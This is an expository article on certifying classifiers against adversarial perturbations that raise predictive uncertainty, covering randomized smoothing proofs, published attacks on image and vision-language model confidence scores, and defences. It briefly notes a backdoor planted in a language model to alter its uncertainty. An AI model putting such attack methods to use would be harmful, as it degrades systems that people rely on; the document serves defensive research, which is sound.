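# Certified robustness against adversarial perturbations that raise predictive uncertainty

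## Uncertainty scores, certified radii and randomized smoothing

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a label from a fixed set of classes. Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that provides mathematical proofs of how a classifier behaves when someone slightly alters its input. Most of these proofs show that the label cannot change within some distance of the original input. A smaller number also cover the uncertainty reported with the label.

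Predictive uncertainty matters because many systems act on a prediction only when the model's uncertainty is low, and otherwise abstain or pass the case to a person. An attacker who cannot change the label may still be able to raise the uncertainty above the limit, so that the system does not act on a correct prediction. A certificate against such an attack is a proof that no change to the input up to a stated size can do this.

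### Classifier outputs and uncertainty scores

Most modern classifiers are neural networks that compute one real number, a logit, for each class. A final softmax step turns the logits z into positive probabilities that add up to one, giving class k the probability p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence.

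An uncertainty score is a number computed from the model's output that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the usual candidates. The simplest is one minus the confidence. Another uses the margin, the gap between the top two probabilities; since a small gap means a near tie, the score is the negative of the margin. The third is the Shannon entropy,

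H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k,

in which each logarithm carries its own probability as a weight. Entropy is zero when one class holds all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K for K classes, when every class holds an equal share. It therefore measures how flat the distribution is. Detavernier and De Bock take logarithms to base 2, which changes only the unit; the entropies below use natural logarithms.

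Two possible outputs of a three-class model show the scores at work.

| Probabilities of A, B, C | Label | One minus confidence | Negative margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | A | 0.30 | −0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | A | 0.60 | −0.05 | 1.08 |

The label is A both times, but every score is higher in the second row, where the entropy is close to its maximum of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The three scores always rank inputs in the same order when there are only two classes, but they can disagree when there are more. For example, the outputs (0.50, 0.50, 0) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have equal confidence, but the first is more uncertain by margin and the second is more uncertain by entropy (0.69 against 1.04). A guarantee about uncertainty therefore always concerns one particular score.

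To use a score, an operator sets an uncertainty threshold θ and withholds every prediction that scores θ or higher. With θ = 1.0 on the entropy, the operator accepts the prediction in the first row of the table and withholds the one in the second. This practice is called selective classification and descends from the "reject option" that C. K. Chow studied in pattern recognition. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, describe it as the normal way deployed vision models operate.

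Rejecting uncertain predictions can greatly reduce the error rate among those accepted. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, that labelled 92.92% of the test images correctly. Gogulapati then chose an entropy threshold meant to keep the error rate among accepted predictions under 5%. The system accepted 84.82% of the test images and was wrong on 2.05% of those, compared with about 7% overall. A person or a slower model has to handle the remaining 15%, and an attacker can try to increase that share.

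None of this makes the scores trustworthy. All three scores come from the network's own output, and one minus the confidence equals the true chance of error only if the network has learned the true probabilities. Networks also make errors with high confidence, which a threshold on these scores does not catch.

### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in each colour of an image. An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change chosen to make the model misbehave on x + δ. The usual measure of its size is the ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖, the ordinary distance between x and x + δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ2 ball of radius r around x contains every input within distance r of x, and the attacker may pick any point in it.

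Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that a perturbation of ℓ2 size 1.0 (with brightness running from 0 to 1) could change one pixel by the full 255 steps of an ordinary image file. A perturbation of the same size could instead change 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8. The ℓ2 ball is a modelling choice, and it leaves out some changes that look harmless to a person. Rotating a picture by a few degrees, for example, usually moves the input a long way in ℓ2 distance.

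There are two ways to argue that a model withstands such changes. One is to attack it with the best known methods and report how often it survives. This evidence is weak because someone may later find a better attack, and usually someone has. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a recent example. Under a standard suite of attacks, the defended model still classified 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 48% on the harder CIFAR-100. Under a stronger attack that Zhang and colleagues built for this defence, the figures fell to 11% and 14%.

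The other way is a certificate, a proof that covers every point in the ball and so holds whatever method the attacker uses. The certified radius is the largest radius the proof covers. Certificates of the kind used here are sound but not complete, in the terms of *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026). If the method certifies a radius, no successful attack exists inside it, but if it fails to certify a radius, an attack may or may not exist.

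A certificate also does not indicate whether the prediction is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of a classifier that returns the same class with a score of 0.75 for every input. It has a certificate at every input but is correct only when that class is the true one. Researchers therefore usually report certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

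### Randomized smoothing

Proving properties of a large neural network directly is hard. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, exact methods had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations, far short of what large image problems require. Randomized smoothing instead wraps the network in a simple procedure and proves a statement about the wrapped version, without needing to know the network's internal structure.

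Call the original model the base classifier f. Take the input x and make many copies of it, adding to every number in every copy an independent random amount from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Run f on each copy and record the class it returns. The shares of copies that go to each class are the votes. The smoothed classifier g returns the class with the largest vote:

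g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε is Gaussian noise of level σ.

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so noise with σ = 0.5 typically moves it a distance of about 28, while the perturbations to guard against have size 1 or less. The distributions of noisy copies around x and x + δ therefore overlap heavily, and an attacker can shift the votes only a little.

How little is the content of the theorem. Let p_A be the vote of the winning class A and p_B the vote of the runner-up B. Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns A at every x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

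R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is the plain radius. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Its inverse Φ⁻¹ takes a probability p and returns the point below which that share of the distribution lies. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. It goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0 and to plus infinity as p approaches 1, so raising a vote share from 0.98 to 0.99 adds far more radius than raising it from 0.60 to 0.61.

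Take σ = 0.5 and votes of 0.80 for class A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for all other classes together. Then Φ⁻¹(0.80) = 0.842 and Φ⁻¹(0.15) = −1.036, and

R = 0.25 × (0.842 + 1.036) = 0.47.

If we knew only the winning class's share of the vote, we would have to assume that a single rival class held the other 0.20, which gives the smaller radius 0.5 × 0.842 = 0.42.

Nobody can compute the vote shares p_A and p_B exactly for a neural network, so they are estimated from samples. The theorem allows a lower confidence bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B. Both must be shares of all the noisy copies, including any that are discarded. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives the example of a system that discards 90% of the noisy copies and assigns 90% of the rest to one class. The correct vote share for that class is 0.09,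 and using 0.9 can give a radius within which the answer changes.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

The proof assumes nothing about f except its votes at x. It then considers the worst case among all functions with those votes when the centre moves by δ. If A still wins the vote in that case, it also wins for the real network.

Fix δ, and let X be a random noisy copy of x and Y a random noisy copy of x + δ. The base classifier returns A on some region of input space. Under X this region has probability p_A, and the worst case is the region of that size whose probability under Y is smallest. For each point z, compare the two densities by the ratio

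(density of Y at z) / (density of X at z).

A point with a low ratio has a high density under X relative to its density under Y. The worst region S should therefore contain the points with the lowest ratios, up to the cutoff t at which its probability under X reaches p_A.

This is the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about statistical tests, and the argument for it is short. Let T be any other region with at least the same probability under X. The points that S and T share cancel out of the comparison. Points in T but outside S have ratios above t, so their probability under Y is at least t times their probability under X. Points in S but outside T have ratios of at most t, so their probability under Y is at most t times that under X. Subtracting,

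P(Y in T) − P(Y in S) ≥ t [P(X in T) − P(X in S)] ≥ 0.

No region keeps less than S does.

For Gaussian noise, the ratio is exp(δ·z/σ² + a constant), which determines the shape of S. Since δ·z increases in the direction of the perturbation and stays the same at right angles to it, the points where the ratio is below a cutoff are those on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The worst region for A is therefore a half-space, on the side the perturbation moves away from.

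The problem now has one dimension. Measure position along δ, starting from x, in units of σ. The copies of x follow a standard Gaussian on this axis, so the boundary of A's half-space must sit at Φ⁻¹(p_A) for A to have its vote. Moving the centre a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary shortens the gap by ‖δ‖/σ, and A keeps at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The same reasoning in mirror image covers the runner-up. Class B gains most if it occupies the half-space at the far end, where the ratios are highest, and its vote can rise to at most

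Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A remains the most probable class as long as the first expression exceeds the second. Since Φ is increasing, this holds exactly when Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ, and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the formula for R.

In the example the worst case develops like this:

| Size of the perturbation | Vote for A, at least | Vote for B, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
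| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.56 |

The other classes start at 0.05 or less, so they cannot match A's vote at a smaller distance than B could. On the Φ⁻¹ scale, each vote changes by at most 1/σ = 2 per unit of distance. In the worst case A's vote falls and B's rises at that rate, so the initial gap of 1.878 closes at a distance of 1.878/4 ≈ 0.47.

Cohen and colleagues also showed that no formula can guarantee a larger radius without more information about f. For any δ longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly these votes at x whose smoothed version no longer returns A at x + δ. This classifier returns A on one half-space, B on the other and the remaining classes in between. Earlier proofs for the same procedure, by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, gave smaller radii. Real networks seldom have such flat boundaries perpendicular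 to the attack, so the label will often hold well beyond R. For a two-class linear classifier, R is the exact distance to the boundary.

The table also shows that, just inside 0.47, the guarantee allows A's lead over B to shrink to almost nothing. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit this to make a procedure that estimates the votes from samples abstain often, even though the true winner has not changed.

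### What the votes leave out

Each noisy copy counts as one vote for its top class, whatever probability the model gives that class. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that a copy classified with 51% confidence therefore counts as much as one classified with 99%. They give the example of a two-class model that returns the same class on 95% of the noisy copies, each time with very low confidence. With σ = 0.5, this model's plain radius is 0.82, nearly twice that of the example above, although the model is close to guessing on every copy.

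In the example, two base classifiers could cast the same votes, and so have the same radius of 0.47, while one gives A a probability of 0.99 on each noisy copy it assigns to A and the other gives 0.51. A system that withholds predictions below 60% confidence would accept the first model's answers on those copies and reject all of the second's. R also doesn't limit how far an attacker can lower the confidence without changing the label. Kumar and colleagues found that the certified radius and the confidence hardly correlate in trained image models.

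## Attacks that raise a model's uncertainty

The plain radius leaves the confidence unprotected, so an attacker can aim at the uncertainty score directly. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

maximise U(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where U is the uncertainty score and ε, the budget, is the largest change the attacker may make. The attack succeeds if U(x) is below the threshold θ and U(x + δ) reaches it. Some attackers add the condition that the label at x + δ must equal the label at x. The model's accuracy then stays the same, and anyone who monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack.

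If a perturbation moves the first of the two outputs compared earlier, (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), to the second, (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the label stays A but the entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.08. If A is the true class, a system with an entropy threshold of 0.95 then withholds a correct answer.

### Uncertainty-raising, overconfidence and label attacks

Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, sort attacks by whether they raise or lower the uncertainty score. An underconfidence attack raises the score and threatens the system's availability, because people stop relying on its output or have to check it themselves. An overconfidence attack lowers the score and threatens the system's integrity, because the system accepts predictions it should have withheld. Neither definition specifies whether the predicted label is correct or whether the attack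 changes it.

Most research on adversarial examples concerns label attacks, in which the attacker moves the input until the model returns a wrong class. The uncertainty can end up high or low. With true class A and θ = 0.95, the three attacks could look like this:

| Attack | Output before | Output after | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty-raising | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.80 → 1.08 | Correct answer A withheld |
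| Overconfidence | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 1.08 → 0.52 | Wrong answer B accepted |
| Label | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.80 → 0.52 | Wrong answer B accepted |

Label attacks often lower uncertainty as a side effect. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that three strong label attacks on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 image collections. An operator therefore can't rely on high uncertainty to reveal a label attack.

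The CLIP attacks had a budget of 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single number in the input. Most attack studies use this norm. With this budget, the attacker can change every colour value of every pixel by up to one brightness step out of 255.

### How the attacks work

Attacks that raise uncertainty often need a smaller perturbation than attacks that change the label. Suppose a neural network assigns different labels to x and x + δ. Its probabilities change continuously along the straight line between the two points, so two classes tie for first place somewhere on that line. At the tie, the margin is zero, the confidence is at most 0.5 and the entropy is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, its value for the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0). A system that withholds predictions with a confidence of 50% or less, or an entropy of 0.69 or more, will therefore withhold its prediction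 by the time the label changes. The argument fails for an entropy threshold of 0.95, because the output can pass from a confident A to a confident B through (0.5, 0.5, 0) without its entropy reaching 0.95.

Attackers solve the maximisation approximately, usually with projected gradient descent. They compute the gradient of the score with respect to the input and take a small step along it, the direction in which the score rises fastest. If the step leaves the ball of allowed inputs, they move back to its edge, and they then repeat the process from the new point. This is a white-box attack because it requires full knowledge of the network. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model. One option is to compute the perturbation on similar networks and hope that it also works on the target.

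### Damage to image classifiers

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a single-step attack that shifts every pixel value by the same small amount ε. The attacker shifts each value in the direction that lowers the model's confidence if the prediction is correct and raises it if the prediction is wrong, which requires the true labels or a good guess at them. If the shift changes the predicted label, the attacker halves ε and tries again, up to 15 times.

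Galil and El-Yaniv measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over every possible share of accepted images. They tested a network called EfficientNetB0 on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They also tested a version that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images with their correct labels. The white-box results were:

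| ε | Average error among accepted, ordinary training | Average error among accepted, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 7.3% |
| 0.00005 | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| 0.0005 | 29.2% | 14.5% |
| 0.005 | 55.3% | 57.0% |

Accuracy stayed at 77.67% for the ordinary network and 76.56% for the adversarially trained one at every budget. If the ordinary network ranked every wrong prediction as more certain than every right one, the average error would be 55.8%. The largest attack therefore reversed the ranking almost completely, and nearly all of the most confident 20% of predictions were wrong.

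These budgets are tiny. Shifting all 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image by 0.0005 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 0.19, compared with the plain radius of 0.47 in the earlier example. A shift of 0.0005 is an eighth of a brightness step, so saving the image as an ordinary file would round the change away. The figures for the smallest budgets therefore apply to an attacker who can write directly to the network's input.

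Galil and El-Yaniv's black-box attack also worked. They computed the perturbations on ten other networks and queried EfficientNetB0 only for its labels. The average error rose from 6.9% to 18.5% at ε = 0.005 and to 30.1% at ε = 0.05. Averaging the outputs of several networks was a useful defence only against small perturbations. At ε = 0.0005, the white-box attack raised the average error to 15.5% for five ResNet50 networks averaged together and 26.9% for a single one, but at ε = 0.005 it raised them to 52.3% and 55.5%.

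Because this attack both raises and lowers the score, its results don't show the effect of raising uncertainty alone. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) tests that effect separately. One of its attacks lowers the model's confidence in every prediction, right or wrong, without changing the predicted label. With a budget of 2/255, this attack raised the calibration error of a ResNet50 on ImageNet from 3.70% to 25.17%. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

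Adversarial training reduced the damage in this test, though the network was worse calibrated to begin with. The same attack raised its calibration error from 9.03% to 13.54%. When Emde and colleagues instead raised the network's confidence, the error fell to 0.91%, so its confidence was too low before any attack. Calibration error doesn't measure how many correct predictions a system would withhold, which also depends on the threshold. Emde and colleagues also give approximate bounds, found by numerical optimisation, on how far an attacker can raise calibration error.

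Other uncertainty scores are also vulnerable. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked Dirichlet-based models. For each class k, such a model outputs a positive number α_k, which works roughly like a count of the evidence for that class. The probability of class k is α_k divided by the sum over all classes. The outputs (70, 20, 10) and (7, 2, 1) both give the probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), but the second represents a tenth of the evidence. A low sum is supposed to indicate an input unlike the training data.

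Kopetzki and colleagues trained four such models on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their uncertainty could separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. The models scored between 54.4 and 82.8, where 100 is perfect separation. The researchers then perturbed only the CIFAR-10 images to make them look unfamiliar. The scores fell to between 17.9 and 28.9 with perturbations of ℓ2 size 0.5, and to between 15.6 and 17.9 with perturbations of size 1.0. Perturbing the house numbers to make them look familiar lowered the scores similarly.

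Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, found it easier to raise a Bayesian neural network's uncertainty on handwritten digits than to lower it on images of letters. Such a network averages its predictions over many plausible settings of its weights. Theirs was small, with two layers of ten neurons, and it classified digits. An ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 raised the entropy on digits so much that entropy was nearly useless for telling them from letters.

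Their experiments with linear regression suggest one limit on such attacks. Part of a prediction's uncertainty comes from randomness in the data, and changing the input did not affect this part in their model. The rest comes from a lack of nearby training data, and the attacker can increase it by moving the input away from the training examples. In a model trained on only ten examples, most of the perturbations pointed away from them. For an input in the middle of the data, even a perturbation of size 1 did not reach the attacker's target.

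### Whether adversarial training helps

Adversarial training is the standard defence against label attacks, but researchers disagree about whether it also protects a model's uncertainty estimates. Galil and El-Yaniv saw no significant gain. They suggest this is because the training examples have large perturbation budgets and cross the boundary between classes, whereas an attack on confidence makes small moves within one class. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) likewise reports that entropy-targeted perturbations hurt an adversarially trained model more than its resistance to standard attacks would suggest.

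Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that adversarial training makes a network less confident in general and narrows its uncertainty span, the range between the lowest and highest uncertainty that an attacker can produce for an input within the budget. They support this with tests of publicly available robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

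A narrow span helps, but an attack may still make the system reject the prediction. An attacker who can move the entropy only between 0.85 and 1.00 can still push it past a threshold of 0.95, while one limited to the wider range of 0.10 to 0.90 cannot. Adversarial training also raises the uncertainty on ordinary inputs, so the operator may have to choose a new threshold.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, July 2026) compared six established adversarial training methods under identical conditions. Several of them raised accuracy under attack but worsened the ranking of errors by uncertainty. The attacks in this benchmark target the label, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so the results concern the side effects of adversarial training more than its resistance to attacks that raise uncertainty.

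Their main measure, called AUGRC, combines the number of errors with the quality of the ranking. Draw two test images at random. AUGRC is the probability that the model misclassifies the first and is no more uncertain about it than about the second. Let e be the error rate. Among pairs of one wrong and one right prediction, let q be the share in which the wrong one looks no more uncertain. Then

AUGRC = e²/2 + e(1 − e)q.

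The first term covers pairs in which both predictions are wrong, and the second covers pairs in which only the first is. Solving for q separates the ranking from the accuracy. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the simplest data augmentation, the published averages give approximately these values:

| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | q, clean | q, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
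| Standard adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 13% | 2% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 19% | 6% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 19% | 7% |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 14% | 3% |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT, two later variants of adversarial training, correctly classify about four percentage points more of the attacked images than the standard method. But they more often rate a wrong prediction as no more uncertain than a correct one, on both clean and attacked images. AUGRC does not fully reflect this weakness. Under attack, IKL-AT has a better AUGRC (11.3%) than the standard method (12.3%) because it makes fewer errors.

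The loss matters in practice. In a comparison that used a different augmentation, TRADES-AWP could accept only 26% of the attacked images, and IKL-AT only 23%, while keeping the error rate among accepted images at 5%. Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT, which trains a Dirichlet-based network and penalises changes in the logarithms of its outputs under attack. It has nearly the same ranking quality as the standard method and higher accuracy.

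### Vision-language and language models

Attacks on confidence also work on models that write free text. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, studied four models that answer questions about images. The attacker could change each colour value in the image by up to 8/255, but every character of the model's answer had to stay the same. To check this, the researchers saved each attacked image as an 8-bit file and generated the answer again.

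They tested seven confidence scores, including the probability of the answer's words and the output of small classifiers trained on the network's internal activity. For each score, they measured the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, which is 0.5 for a useless score. Each score's median across the four models and three question sets was between 0.72 and 0.83 on clean images and at most 0.09 under attack. With the attack, 83 of the 84 combinations of model, question set and score fell below 0.5.

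Those figures assume an attacker who knows which answers are correct. An attacker without that knowledge can lower confidence wherever it is high and raise it wherever it is low. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried this on two of the seven scores, and the results fell to between 0.26 and 0.46. This attack is weaker than the full one, but the scores still rank wrong answers above right ones more often than not.

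They also simulated a system that accepts or withholds answers by confidence. In one test, accepting every answer would have given 50% accuracy. The answers the system accepted were 74.4% correct on clean images and 18.2% correct under attack. Defences had limited success. Adversarial training made the small classifiers more robust only by making them less informative on clean images. A second, independent model that judged the answers scored 0.57 on average when the attacker had no access to it and 0.29 when the attacker had full access.

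This attack needs full knowledge of the model and a separate computation for each image, and the perturbations do not transfer to other models. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced the range over which the attacker could move the confidence by a quarter to two thirds. The main results also combine raising and lowering the confidence, as in Galil and El-Yaniv's work.

Attacks on text-only language models have used other methods. Khanmohammadi and colleagues cite Zeng and colleagues (2024), who planted a backdoor during training to alter a model's uncertainty on multiple-choice questions, and Bakman and colleagues (2025), who showed that changes to the prompt can make uncertainty estimates worse at ranking answers.

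Some attacks change the model instead of the input. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes how to train a network to be unsure about inputs from a chosen region while still giving them the correct label. *Towards Unveiling Predictive Uncertainty Vulnerabilities* (2025) shows that an attacker can make a model underconfident or overconfident by submitting malicious requests to delete training data. A certified radius applies to one fixed model, so it does not protect against either attack.

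### Whether a withheld prediction is a failure

When a perturbation makes a model uncertain, this can be seen as a successful attack or as the correct response to an unreliable input. Some researchers train models to become uncertain on perturbed inputs.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, start from a weakness of ordinary adversarial training. It teaches the network to be confident everywhere inside the training budget, and attackers then find confident errors just outside it. Their method, CCAT, instead teaches the network to become less sure as the perturbation grows. The training target for an attacked image is

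λ × (all probability on the correct class) + (1 − λ) × (equal probability for every class),

with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖/ε))^ρ. Here ‖δ‖ is the ℓ∞ size of the perturbation, and ρ sets how quickly the confidence should fall. With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target probability of the correct class is 1 for a clean image, 0.41 at a tenth of the budget and 0.10 at half of it.

The network learns to be unsure near the edge of the ball and tends to stay unsure beyond it. A confidence threshold, set to reject at most 1% of the correctly classified clean images, then filters out the attacks. This protected against larger perturbations than those used in training, and against other norms. Stutz and colleagues tested the defence by searching for perturbations that produce a confident wrong answer. Their evaluation counted a perturbation that only makes the model unsure as a stopped attack.

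The CCAT paper also gives a case in which requiring the same confident answer throughout the ball must fail. Suppose there are only two possible inputs, 0 and ε, with different correct labels. Each lies within the other's ball, so ordinary adversarial training requires contradictory answers and can at best get the more common input right. CCAT can get both right because it requires confidence only at the inputs themselves.

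Kopetzki and colleagues argue instead that a model should still give the correct answer, and not abstain, when a perturbation has a small norm. They use human vision as the standard and point out that people don't change their answer when an image changes in a way that carries no meaning, which is usually the case when the norm is small.

*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives each rejection a loss that depends on the size of the perturbation. Its example is a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to step in. One of its loss functions is (1 − r/ε)^t, where r is the size of the perturbation, ε is the largest size allowed, and t sets how quickly the loss falls as r grows. The loss is 1 for rejecting a clean image, the same as for a wrong answer, and 0 for rejecting an image with a perturbation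 of size ε.

They found that CCAT performs well only when rejections are not penalized. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it rejected 1.82% of the clean test images. With a perturbation budget of 0.4, it resisted attack on 75.50% of the images if rejecting a perturbed image always counted as resisting. Yet for 99.30% of the test images, some perturbation of 0.02 or less made it reject. That 99.30% is the success rate of an uncertainty-raising attack against a fixed threshold, although the model was trained to behave this way.

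The two perturbation sizes in this experiment test each view. A change of 0.02 is about five brightness steps, and a person would still read the same digit. Rejecting the input is a failure by the standard of Kopetzki and colleagues, and it receives a penalty of 0.95 under Chen and colleagues' function with t = 1. The CCAT target lowers the confidence even at this distance, so almost anyone with access to the input can stop the system from answering. For perturbations this small, the case for answering correctly is much stronger than the case for rejecting.

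At 0.4 it is harder to say whether the model should answer. An attacker can fade a black-and-white digit until its darkest pixels are at 0.4 and its lightest at 0.6. A person could still read it, so by Kopetzki and colleagues' standard the model should still classify it. Chen and colleagues do not penalize rejecting it, arguing that abstaining may be the best option when a model cannot classify an input correctly. At 0.5 the attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier can recover the digit and the only sensible response is to abstain.

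Chen and colleagues' evaluation splits the perturbation budget ε at a fraction α. For perturbations up to αε, the system must accept the correct answer. Between αε and ε it may also reject, but it must never accept a wrong answer. They proved for two classes that this is easier than answering correctly throughout the ball. Suppose the system is an ordinary classifier that rejects every input within a distance b of its decision boundary. An image that starts more than αε + b from the boundary stays outside this band under perturbations up to αε, so the system accepts it. An image that starts more than ε − b away can cross the boundary by less than b under the full budget, so the system rejects it if it crosses.

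The best choice of b makes the two distances equal, at (1 + α)ε/2. With ε = 0.4 and α = 0.25, the original classifier needs to withstand perturbations only up to 0.25. The system then answers correctly for all perturbations up to 0.1 and accepts no wrong answer for perturbations up to 0.4.

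## The radius within which the label stays fixed and uncertainty stays low

A system that must keep answering despite tiny changes to its input needs a certificate that rules out withheld predictions as well as wrong ones. The plain radius rules out only wrong labels. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (Däubener, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) extends it by adding "uncertain" to the answers the base classifier can give. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues then covers withheld predictions without a new proof.

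### "Uncertain" as an extra class

The construction uses a base classifier f, an uncertainty score u and a threshold θ. Däubener and colleagues allow u to be any function of the input whose high values indicate a likely misclassification, such as entropy, one minus the confidence, or the negative margin. The score can also come from a method that takes more computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and compares the outputs.

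The uncertainty-equipped classifier f_θ puts the three together:

f_θ(x) = "confident c" if f(x) = c and u(x) < θ,

f_θ(x) = "uncertain" if u(x) ≥ θ.

A ten-class model therefore has eleven possible answers. The wrapper uses only the label and the score, so the network needs no retraining.

Smoothing works as before, except that each noisy copy now votes for one of the answers of f_θ. With entropy as the score and θ = 0.95, three noisy copies of the same image might vote like this:

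| Probabilities of A, B, C on the copy | Entropy | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 | Confident A |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | Uncertain |
| 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.52 | Confident B |

The smoothed classifier g_θ returns the answer with the most votes, which may be "uncertain".

The extra "uncertain" class distinguishes the two earlier models, which have the same plain radius of 0.47 but give A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.51, respectively, on the copies they assign to it. With a confidence threshold of 60%, the first model still casts 80% of its votes for A. The second casts at least 80% of its votes for "uncertain", so its smoothed version withholds the prediction.

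### Deriving the radius

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires only that the base classifier map each input, deterministically or at random, to one answer from a finite set. The proof does not depend on what the answers mean, so f_θ qualifies as a base classifier.

Let p_A,θ be the vote for "confident A", and suppose that this is the winning answer at x. Let v be the largest vote among all the other answers, with "uncertain" included. By the half-space argument, after a perturbation of size d the vote for "confident A" is still at least

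Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A,θ) − d/σ).

Another answer that starts with vote p can reach at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + d/σ). This limit increases with p, so the answer that starts with v is the most dangerous one. "Confident A" keeps winning as long as its lower limit exceeds that rival's upper limit, which gives the consistent-and-confident radius:

R_CC = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A,θ) − Φ⁻¹(v)).

At every x + δ with ‖δ‖ < R_CC, the smoothed classifier g_θ returns "confident A".

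In the running example, σ is 0.5 and the plain votes are 0.80 for A, 0.15 for B and 0.05 for the rest. Suppose that the threshold sends a fifth of all copies to "uncertain": 0.10 that had voted for A, 0.07 for B and 0.03 for the rest. The votes are now 0.70 for A, 0.20 for "uncertain", 0.08 for B and 0.02 for the rest. The strongest rival is "uncertain", and

R_CC = 0.25 × (Φ⁻¹(0.70) − Φ⁻¹(0.20)) = 0.25 × (0.524 + 0.842) = 0.34.

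| Size of the perturbation | Confident A, at least | Uncertain, at most | Confident B, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.32 |

The last row is at the plain radius. The plain certificate guarantees the label A up to that distance, but "uncertain" could receive more than half the votes. An attacker with a budget between 0.34 and 0.47 may therefore be able to make the system withhold a correct answer whose label is certified.

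As with the plain radius, no formula based only on these votes can guarantee a larger one. The worst case is now a network that predicts A with low uncertainty on one half-space and has high uncertainty on the opposite one.

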